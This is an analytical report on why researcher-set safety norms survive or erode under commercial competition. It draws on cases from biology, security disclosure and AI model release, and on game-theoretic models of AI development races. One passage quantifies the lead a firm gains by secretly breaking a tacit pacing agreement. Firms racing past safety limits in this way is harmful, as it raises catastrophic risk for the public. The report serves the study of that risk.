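# How commercial competition weakens safety norms set by researchers

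## What a researcher-set safety norm is, and what counts as its survival

Researchers in several fields have agreed among themselves to hold back work they thought dangerous, usually before any law required it. They have paused experiments, delayed publications and released systems in stages. Only some of these agreements survived the arrival of companies. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program still tell its maker privately before they publish, and *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (The Decoder, 2026) describes this as standard practice. OpenAI hoped for a similar custom in 2019, when it released the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of successively larger versions of its language model GPT-2, but the field did not adopt this as a rule. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between the announcement of GPT-2 and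 the release of its largest weights, and no delay for Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's later gpt-oss.

Commercial competition is one possible explanation for differences like this, and an easy one to suggest. Testing it requires first agreeing on what counts as a norm, as commerce and as survival.

A researcher-set norm is a rule of restraint that practitioners of a field adopt for safety reasons before any law requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people comply with a social norm because they expect others to comply, believe that others approve of complying, and prefer to comply when both conditions hold. This conditionality matters most when there is money to be made. A virologist who will put off an experiment only as long as rival laboratories do is following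 a norm. Competition has much less effect on a virologist who would put it off whatever the rivals did, because that restraint is a personal scruple.

The encyclopedia entry compares social norms to a grammar, which nobody designed. That comparison fits researchers' safety rules poorly, because scientists drafted many of them deliberately, at conferences and in published statements. These rules still survive because of the expectations that Bicchieri describes, but their deliberate origin makes them easier to study, since there is often a dated text to compare with what people later did.

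Laws, company policies and technical standards are easy to confuse with norms because they can require the same behaviour. A state enforces a law, even on people who disagree with it. In 2026 Ashley Smart reported, in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, that a rider on US federal spending bills has for roughly a decade kept the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with gene-edited embryos. Many scientists would have advised against such trials anyway, but the rider also stops scientists who disagree. A company policy binds only that company's staff, and the company can rewrite it. A technical standard is a written specification that outsiders can use to check conduct.

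One practice can take several of these forms at once. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tells developers about serious security flaws before it tells the public. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* follows the older custom of computer security, sets a rule for Transluce's own staff, and is meant to satisfy requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluators. Watching Transluce's behaviour would not reveal whether the custom, the rule or the standard was keeping the practice in place. It is more useful to ask what would happen to Transluce if it abandoned the practice, and who would make that happen.

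### What enforces a norm

Colleagues usually enforce a norm that has no law behind it. Horne, Tinkler and Przepiorka, in *Behavioral Regularities and Norm Stickiness*, describe norms as rules that people agree on to some extent and enforce socially, so anyone who breaks one expects a bad reaction. In research, peer reviewers can refuse to recommend a rule-breaker's paper, hiring committees can pass over its author, grant panels can fund somebody else, and laboratories that hold useful samples, data or machines can decline to collaborate. Most of this enforcement works through reputation and needs no formal decision.

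There is some evidence that informal norms restrain researchers. Joanna Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 scientists about limits on their research. CBS News reported that half felt constrained by formal limits, and even more by unspoken rules. The study relied on self-reports and covered many kinds of controversial research, so it is weak evidence about safety norms in particular. A single case from AI is more directly relevant. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts how the independent researcher Connor Leahy reproduced GPT-2 in 2019 and announced that he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI's plan. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, he kept it private, although nobody had the power to stop him from publishing it.

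All of these sanctions work only on someone who wants something from the rest of the field. A cold reception at the next conference does very little harm to a biologist whose salary comes from an investor, whose results will never go to a journal and whose collaborators all work in the same building.

A gatekeeper is a body whose refusal stops the work, such as a funder, a journal, a patent licensor or a regulator. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, which licenses two of the newer gene-editing methods, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use to modify the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos, whose DNA passes to descendants). A start-up needs such a licence to use those methods. Non-profit institutions and government agencies do not need one for internal research, so the Broad has more control over companies than over universities.

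An adviser who cannot block a decision is not a gatekeeper, however eminent. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a review board to advise developers on giving outside researchers access to large AI models. The developer would have kept the final decision, but it could have overridden the board only in public, which would again have put its reputation at risk.

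### How to recognise commercialisation

Commercialisation is the process by which companies, investors and paying customers come to decide what work is done in a field and when. It happens gradually. To help date it, an outsider can observe who pays for the work, who employs the researchers, who owns the results, and how much a month's delay costs.

In embryo editing, the signs appeared together. Smart reports that Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, invested in Preventive, a start-up founded to study embryo editing. The biologist Aleksei Mikhalchenko left Oregon Health & Science University in 2025 to help launch the company e184 Repro. Patents and licences like the Broad Institute's had already partly settled ownership. Expectations about timing changed as well. Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley that with good funding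 one could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. A month earlier, three professional societies had estimated that the safety research alone would take "much more than a decade".

The cost of delay is the sign that bears most directly on restraint. A university group that pauses for six months still has its salaries and building, and mainly risks another group publishing first. A start-up with $12 million in the bank and costs of $1 million a month would spend half its money during the same pause.

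Commerce does not always push against caution. Commey writes a private laboratory's payoff from a way of releasing a model as *U* = *π* − *χJ*, where *π* is profit, *J* is the total harm discounted over time, and *χ* is the share of that harm which falls on the laboratory. When *χ* is close to zero, the laboratory chooses the most profitable release, whether or not it is the cautious one. Keeping a model behind a paid service protects subscription income, while giving the weights away can win users for a platform or undercut a competitor's product. A company may therefore keep a cautious-looking rule because it is profitable, in which case its good conduct is poor evidence that the norm is strong.

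### Five outcomes

Judging what happened to a norm requires knowing which acts it originally covered, whom it bound, and when or on what condition it was supposed to end. A norm can have five possible outcomes relative to those terms.

- *Held.* Practitioners inside and outside companies still follow the original terms, and colleagues still object to anyone who does not. There must also have been at least one occasion when somebody gave up money or time in order to comply.
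- *Narrowed.* The rule still binds, but it covers fewer acts or fewer people than before, or demands a shorter wait, and no finding about the risk accounts for the cut.
- *Lapsed.* Practitioners openly do what the rule forbade, see no need to explain themselves, and lose nothing among their peers.
- *Codified.* A contract, funding condition, technical standard or law now contains the rule's main demand. Someone who privately rejects the norm has to comply anyway, or lose the contract, the grant or the licence.
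- *Revised because the evidence changed.* The people who altered the rule named a factual assumption behind it, outsiders can confirm that the assumption has failed, and the new terms follow from the new facts.

Two of these can be true at once. For example, if a legislature writes only half of a norm into law, the norm is both codified and narrowed.

A norm counts as "held" only if people kept to it when that meant giving something up. Otherwise the label would also cover norms that nobody was tempted to break. Mikhalchenko told Undark that in six years of working on embryo editing he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to take it to the clinic, and that in 2025 several companies suddenly did. Researchers who kept to the rule before then had little commercial reason to break it.

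Telling "narrowed" from "revised" is harder, since the rule shrinks in both cases. The clearest example of a revision comes from computer security. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, would cut the time between its private report of a flaw and publication from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich's reason for cutting the period by two thirds was that AI now lets attackers find the same flaws sooner, so a long silence protects users less than it did. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gave much the same reason for a similar cut. Both companies sell AI models, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. The Decoder describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw in an online shop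 and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. This is only one case, but it is the kind of evidence the test requires.

"Lapsed" is the label most open to challenge. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that scholars of international relations declare norms dead far too readily. They examine four norms said to have died, including those against torture and mercenaries, and find that the norms had instead become obsolete, changed in content or been replaced by others. They also warn that compliance is a poor measure of whether a norm has survived, because a norm can recover from long periods of violation.

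The warning is fair, and it is why the tests above cover how colleagues react as well as what people do. But Percy and Sandholtz count a norm as dead only when it no longer exists in any form, and the norms they study are embedded in large bodies of law and custom. A rule that a few dozen laboratories adopted last year has much less law and custom around it. By their standard, staged release is also alive, because the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still lists it as an option for developers, though an option is much weaker than a rule. A norm's name can also outlast its content. For example, the LessWrong post *staged release* criticizes how much vaguer the term has become since GPT-2.

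A norm must also have existed before it can lapse. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2022, three years after OpenAI's experiment, that their field "currently lacks norms on release". If only a handful of practitioners ever expected each other to comply, the supposed norm is more accurately called a proposal that did not catch on.

### Why an ended norm may have succeeded

Some safety norms are meant to be temporary, so their ending is not in itself a failure. A moratorium, for example, is an agreed halt to a kind of work for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Molecular biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) in 1974 and resumed them after a conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety guidelines in February 1975.

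When a moratorium should end depends on its purpose. The legal scholar Edward Parson and a co-author, writing about climate engineering, distinguish moratoria that manage risk, moratoria that arise from conflicts of principle, and moratoria that serve as moves in a bargain. New safety data can justify ending a moratorium meant to manage risk, but they would not resolve a conflict of principle. If a moratorium based on principle ends the week such data appear, something else probably ended it.

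Whether a norm survived is a separate question from whether it deserved to, and survival is not always good. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and estimates that forgoing them during the COVID-19 pandemic led to between 100,000 and a million deaths, though this estimate is rough and contestable.

### Three kinds of competition

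Scientists and states race against their rivals, as companies do. Scientists race for credit, because the first to publish tends to get the prize and the professorship, and states race for military or economic advantage. Any of these rivalries can lead to defection, which means breaking or leaving a shared norm while others still keep it. Defectors of all three kinds often give the same excuse, that somebody less careful would have done it anyway.

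Companies, scientists and governments gain different things from going first. A company gains customers, investment or a patent position. A scientist gains priority, which is worth having even if nobody can ever sell the result. A government gains an advantage over another government, and may fund or protect the work without any prospect of revenue. To separate these motives, we can imagine removing one gain at a time and ask whether whoever broke the norm would still have hurried. If a researcher with no product, investor or patent rushes into print, commerce is a bad explanation, however much money the field attracts later.

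The motives sometimes mix. Meta and DeepSeek released the weights of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 on the day they announced the models. Commey notes that Meta acknowledged that a widely adopted ecosystem of models benefits the company. Commey treats R1 as an industrial example of China's policy of promoting open-source communities abroad, but DeepSeek is also a company with competitors. The accurate entry for such cases is "both", with any evidence about which motive came first.

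### The seven cases

This report compares seven norms. Three come from biology and involve a halt or a limit on experiments: the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, the pauses in gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties), and the restraint on heritable genome editing (changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change). The fourth is the screening of DNA orders, in which companies that make DNA are expected to check what they are selling and to whom. The fifth, from computer security, is the private disclosure of flaws. The last two, from AI, are staged release and the later safety commitments of AI companies.

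In each case, practitioners proposed or adopted restraint before a law required it, and left enough dated records to compare what they promised with what they did. The cases differ widely in how much commerce they involve. Gain-of-function research has few paying customers, so it is the closest to a control. If its norms also weakened, commercial pressure cannot be the only cause. The cases also differ in their institutions. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) observed that biotechnology and computer security already had established procedures for restricting the release of harmful results, and cited them as precedents for AI.

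All seven are well known, however, which makes them a biased sample. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how often technological restraint has worked, because they remember dramatic failures and pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. Even when the record survives, later readers tend to assume that the abandoned technology would never have worked, and so miss the restraint. AI Impacts lists several other candidates, including geoengineering, which it values at a trillion dollars a year or more by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back geoengineering experiments.

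There is also a bias in the other direction, toward norms that held, which Maas does not discuss. A norm usually becomes famous because somebody wrote it down and journalists took an interest, and both help to enforce it. If four laboratories had an unwritten understanding that dissolved when a company hired half the staff, it would leave almost no trace. It is hard to know which bias is larger, so the share of the seven norms that held is no guide to how often such norms hold in general.

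## How competition raises the price of keeping a voluntary rule

The seven cases can still test predictions about what competition does to a voluntary rule. Those predictions start from what a firm loses by keeping the rule. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race for supremacy in AI in which developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost that the others avoid and also advance more slowly. A monopolist would pay the direct cost too, but the delay hurts a firm much more when a rival is using the time to advance.

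### Where the cost comes from

The number of customers a supplier loses by delaying a product depends on how long the delay lasts and how many rivals are selling during it. If every supplier waits three months, most customers buy the product three months later. A supplier that does not wait takes some of the others' customers permanently, especially where changing suppliers is difficult. For example, a hospital that has trained its staff on one system will not retrain them when a more careful firm releases its own a few months later. If losing customers is what weakens norms, firms would abandon a delay soon after a rival's launch, and rules that postpone a sale would weaken faster than rules about work no customer is waiting for.

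A pause would use up some of a start-up's cash even if it had no rivals, but investors are less willing to wait when they could fund a faster competitor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers whether insurers could discipline AI developers, argues that the short-term constraints of a race for market dominance may lead a firm to forgo safety spending that would serve its long-term interests. Within one market, then, firms with large reserves or patient owners are likely to keep a rule longer than firms that need cash, and breaches are likely to cluster before fundraising.

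Researchers who dislike a rule can also take a job where it does not apply, which is often easier than arguing against it for years. The strict employer then has to hire more slowly or pay more. Moving also puts the researcher beyond most of the sanctions that colleagues can impose. If this effect is important, people who break a norm will often be former staff of institutions that kept it, and they will break it after they leave.

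Secrecy makes breaking a voluntary rule more advantageous because rivals respond later. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, calculate this advantage for two AI firms that have tacitly agreed to advance no faster than safety research does. If full speed is 1, safety research advances at speed *g*, and each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag *L*, then a firm that secretly runs at full speed builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. For example, if safety research moves at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the cheating firm is three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out. By this reasoning, norms about visible acts, such as publishing or selling, should last longer than norms about work inside a laboratory. That prediction is hard to test because outsiders can't tell a hidden breach from compliance until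 someone leaks it.

Finally, new firms enter that never agreed to the rule. Their arrival gives everyone a reason to doubt that others will comply, even if no signatory has changed its mind. Entrants also have little standing among the people who made the rule, so they have little to lose by annoying them. If entry is what weakens the rule, the first firm to break it is likely to be an entrant, and the original signatories will probably cite that firm when they follow.

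Many people in AI say that these pressures bind them. Fudan University's summary of a 2026 report on a possible pause gives the usual reasoning, that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the field safer. The AI Daily Brief describes a letter from staff at the leading companies that makes a similar claim about competitive pressure. Companies that would rather not stop have an incentive to believe this. In the same month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. So a company can stop alone, at least for a while and after a serious scare, though how much it would lose with each further week is a separate question.

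### Unravelling, in an invented example

In this example with invented numbers, five identical firms each decide whether to delay a product for safety testing. A firm that delays loses 2 + 2(4 − *k*), where *k* is the number of other firms that delay. A firm that doesn't delay loses 5 in reputation. Each firm chooses the option with the smaller loss.

If all five firms delay, each loses 2 by delaying, which is well below 5, so none has a reason to stop. If one firm defects anyway, the remaining four each lose 4, which is still below 5, so they keep delaying. If a second firm defects, the remaining three would each lose 6 by delaying, so they defect too. In this process, called unravelling, each defection makes the next one more attractive, and past a certain point the remaining firms all defect without any further push.

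| Other firms that delay | Cost of delaying | Best choice if skipping costs 5 | If skipping costs 7 | If skipping costs 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 3 | 4 | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 2 | 6 | Skip | Delay | Delay |
| 1 | 8 | Skip | Skip | Delay |
| 0 | 10 | Skip | Skip | Delay |

With a penalty of 7, the norm survives two defections, because the other three firms would rather lose 6 by delaying than 7 by defecting. A third defection still destroys it. With a penalty of 11, delaying is the best choice whatever the others do, since even a firm that delays alone loses only 10. Keeping the rule then no longer depends on what firms expect of each other, which is roughly what codification is meant to achieve.

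On these numbers, defecting is a mistake for the first two firms, so the formula doesn't explain why they do it. They must be unusual in some way. Perhaps one is a new entrant with no reputation to lose and the other is about to run out of money. The mechanisms above therefore matter together, because one produces the unusual firm and another means that its defection harms the firms still following the rule.

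The example also shows why a good record of compliance can mislead. Suppose the market becomes more competitive, so that each defector adds 4 to every other firm's cost of complying instead of 2. When all five firms comply, complying still costs each of them 2, and an observer would see no change. But a single defection now raises the cost to 6, which is more than the reputational penalty of 5, so the norm ends. Even if each defector adds only 2, a single defection can end the norm if the penalty shrinks as firms defect. This seems likely, because a firm that has skipped the delay is in a poor position to criticize others for skipping it. If one defection cuts the penalty from 5 to 3, the other four firms will defect too, because complying would cost them 4.

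A voluntary rule is harder to restore than to keep. Once every firm has stopped following it, a firm that returns to it alone loses 10. With a penalty of 5, four firms would have to return together before delay became worthwhile for each of them; with a penalty of 7, three would be enough. If rules unravel this way, we should therefore expect long periods of compliance, a fast collapse, and no spontaneous recovery. A slow decline in which firms leave one at a time, years apart, would not fit this pattern well. Real firms differ, though, and a few with a lot of reputation at stake might keep complying after the others have left.

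Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of participants play a game in which a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

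The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, the most robust predictor was the opponent's last move. In one full specification, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.9. Being ahead made players more cautious, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for their first move. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment. Because every pair was competing, the study also cannot show how much competition itself changed people's behavior.

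### Racing to the precipice

In the five-firm example the firms either delay or skip, but in the best-known model of an AI race they choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of finishing first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

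A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For a company, *e* would measure how much it loses when a competitor succeeds first.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose that a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than watching a rival win. Against that, the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

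*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. Adding teams lowers *s* because a team that seldom wins gives less weight to what would happen if it did. The reward for cutting a corner stays the same while the expected cost to the team shrinks.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. If each team knows its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses its precautions based on its lead over the second-place team, and takes few when that lead is narrow. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

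| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

So more teams and more knowledge both increase the risk here, but not in every case. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams reduce the risk, because the best of many teams is rarely weak. When enmity and *μ* are both low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

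A more serious limitation is that each team chooses only once. Teams can't watch, threaten or make deals with their rivals, so a norm can't develop. The model also gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this assumes the disaster hurts all of them equally. A company whose mistakes mostly harm strangers would have less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

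Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that adjust their speed continuously, and they reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the yearly risk of disaster beyond that point is a constant *λ*, the firms can sustain a safe pace when *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and racing stops being stable once *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. For example, if *α* = 12%, *β* = 4% and *g* = ½, the firms race when the risk is below 4% a year and hold back when it is above 6%. Between 4% and 6%, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

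Visibility helps in this model because the firms restrain each other by threatening to race if the other does. In that middle range, the threat works only if they would notice a breach soon enough. The two results about information are compatible because teams use the information differently in each case. In a single contest, a team uses what it knows of a rival's strength to judge how much risk it must take to win, while in a continuing relationship it uses the rival's progress to check whether the rival has kept its side of the agreement. A norm should therefore work better where members can check one another's conduct, and worse just after somebody reveals that the race is close.

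The risk in these thresholds is the risk to the firms' own profits, which limits where the optimistic half of the result applies. A pathogen that escaped from one laboratory might kill many people while most companies in the industry stayed in business. For harms like that, *λ* is small, and the model predicts that firms will race.

The risk of a disaster that would ruin everybody may not stop firms from racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value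 for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm outside the race would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds similar self-destructive racing when the winner takes a large prize and later arrivals get very little.

The main difference between these models and Fudenberg and Koh's is what a firm earns if it doesn't win. In the pacing model, both firms keep making money, so each has something to protect. If only the first firm earns anything, the others gain very little from a truce. Norms should therefore be weakest in fields where one patent, product or dominant platform takes most of the market.

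### When someone acts without any commercial motive

A norm can also break without any commercial motive. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which every member wants only the common good and any member can act alone, for instance by publishing a dangerous result. Each member estimates the value of acting, with some error. If acting would be harmful, most members will recognise this, but whether anyone acts depends on the member with the most favourable estimate.

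If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking that the act is beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

Suppose the true value of the act is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then *p* is about 16%, so a single person would probably refrain. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. It rises because a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates the act's value enough to go ahead, even if no one becomes greedier or more careless.

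This explanation is the main rival to the commercial one, though commerce can contribute to the effect, because investors may fund people whom a university would have turned down. Cheaper equipment and better software also increase *N*, even without investors. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who judge a project to be bad may stop developing the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those still able to act may lean toward the enthusiasts. In such a group *p* is higher than among all the people who understand the work.

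The formula assumes that the members' errors are independent and that they act on their first estimates. If they all rely on the same mistaken study, a large group is not much more dangerous than a small one. Members who understand their situation can also require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold for each member is an estimated value of 0.54 in a group of two and 1 in a group of four. For this reason, the LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues against treating the curse as a flaw that afflicts any set of agents. The practical remedies are to share evidence, take a vote or defer to the group, and Bostrom and colleagues give the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA as an example.

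It is less clear that more deference would be good in general. Bostrom and colleagues admit that when they check their principle against history, dissidents who ignored their contemporaries were often right. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the admission. This dispute is about whether a norm deserves to last, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic of how norms break.

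Norm-breaking caused by the unilateralist's curse can be distinguished from norm-breaking caused by competition. Someone who breaks a norm because of the curse should have thought the risk was small before there was any money in breaking it, and should sometimes change course after hearing other people's reasons, as Connor Leahy did over GPT-2. Someone under competitive pressure may fully agree about the danger and go ahead anyway. A promise from rivals to wait might help that person hold back, but better evidence of the danger would not help much.

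### Does competition make people less scrupulous?

Besides increasing what people give up by showing restraint, competition might make them care less about doing harm. A famous experiment by Falk and Szech suggested this. More participants were willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave mixed results.

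In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues tried to settle the question by running many experimental designs at once. They invited research teams to each design an online experiment with a competitive condition and a control condition, using real money and no deception. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers picked 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. In January 2022, the organisers randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each, and to one of the two conditions within each experiment.

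Huber and colleagues describe one design in which participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and received £0.10 for each. In the competitive condition, participants also received a £0.70 bonus if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. The measure of immorality was how much people exaggerated. In another design, participants could win £10 in a contest among 25 people and then decided how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity.

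Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average. The pooled effect was −0.085 standard deviations when the organisers used each team's own planned analysis (95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022) and −0.086 when they analysed every design in the same way (−0.144 to −0.027). Only the second result met their strict preset threshold of *P* < 0.005. If behaviour follows a normal distribution, an effect of this size means that a randomly chosen person from the control condition would behave better than a randomly chosen competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

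Results varied across the designs far more than sampling error can explain. Four showed a clear negative effect and one a clear positive effect. Someone who ran one of the 45 designs at random could expect a result anywhere from −0.48 to 0.31. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly gave no real evidence of harm alone, and excluding four designs in which people dropped out of the two conditions at different rates shrank the average effect to about −0.065. More intense competition may not always produce more unethical behaviour. *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* cites an experiment in which competition of medium intensity produced the most.

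Field studies of industries that regulate themselves are closer to the situation of a laboratory director with a payroll than an experiment in which strangers play online for pennies. But the pooled experiment used random assignment on a large scale, and it gives little support to the idea that competition corrupts people in general. The explanation therefore has to rest mostly on the cost of keeping the rule. Even so, a small average effect could matter when a norm is already close to failing, because in the five-firm example two unusual firms are enough to make the rest abandon it.

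### How competition can support a safety rule

Customers dislike products that hurt them, so a careless firm may lose business to a careful one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead AI firms to invest considerably in safety, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. A bank, for example, wants software that doesn't leak account details, so a supplier that prevents leaks can advertise this. The argument is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because a buyer cannot easily compare two suppliers' chances of causing an epidemic and would bear only a small part of the harm. The paper cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities as signs that they neglect these risks.

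Some companies say that a careful firm at the front of a field can lead its competitors to raise their safety standards, an effect known as a "race to the top". Dubach observes in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks share features with Anthropic's policy. But companies under similar pressure from regulators might write similar documents without copying anyone, so the claim is hard to test. The evidence for copying would be stronger if rivals adopted a costly measure soon after the careful firm did and before any regulator had asked for it. Dubach also doubts that rivals will want to follow a company that has started to take their contracts.

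A race to the top is also possible in the five-firm example, since each firm that returns to the rule reduces the others' loss from following it by 2. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that devices that commit a firm to caution can improve outcomes in some markets. According to the University of Chicago account, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. Making that commitment convincing is difficult, because a published policy that the company can rewrite next year does little to bind it.

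Established firms may also want a strict rule for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the same account that a company can support regulation because common constraints relieve it of the need to cut safety to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Under either motive, established firms should press for codification when less careful entrants appear, but the rules they want should differ. A firm that wants relief from competitive pressure should accept a rule that slows it down too, whereas a firm that wants protection should ask for one that it already meets and newcomers will find expensive.

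The effect of accidents depends on who pays for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability can deter a firm even when the risk of a shared catastrophe does not, because a liable firm must pay for the harm it causes. Angry customers can also deter a firm, without a court, if they learn of the harm and can tell whose product caused it. Norms against such harms should survive when companies enter the field, and may become stricter. Where the victims are strangers and nobody can trace the cause, competition gives firms no such reason for restraint, and a norm is likely to need a gatekeeper.

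## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 pause and the first biotechnology companies

Molecular biologists agreed to pause some gene-splicing experiments before anyone had a product that the pause could delay. In 1970 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg suggested that a graduate student, Janet Mertz, join a monkey virus to a virus that infects bacteria and put the result into bacteria. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes, and Berg dropped the idea. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's history for a US bioethics commission, describes how the worry returned in 1973, when Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford began splicing genes in bacteria.

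In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another). The committee also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory body and called for an international meeting. It conceded that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

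Scientists seem to have kept to the pause. Cook-Deegan knows of no violation, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. Irving Johnson of the drug maker Eli Lilly later wrote that work in his organisation also stopped until after the international meeting. But the pause was a mild test of commercial restraint, because the meeting came only seven months after the letter and no firm was yet selling anything made with the technique.

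About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Containment could be physical, such as a laboratory with controlled ventilation, or biological, such as a weakened strain of bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and the participants continued to defer some kinds of experiment altogether. They also foresaw that large-scale use of the technique in industry, medicine and agriculture might later cause serious problems.

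The new NIH advisory committee (RAC) adopted the Asilomar draft as interim rules as soon as the conference ended. Within about a year the agreement was weakening. In the spring of 1976, NIH director Donald Fredrickson had to decide whether to delay formal guidelines while his staff studied their environmental impact. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he writes that he refused partly because the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech only that spring, so academic impatience explains this early weakening better than commerce does.

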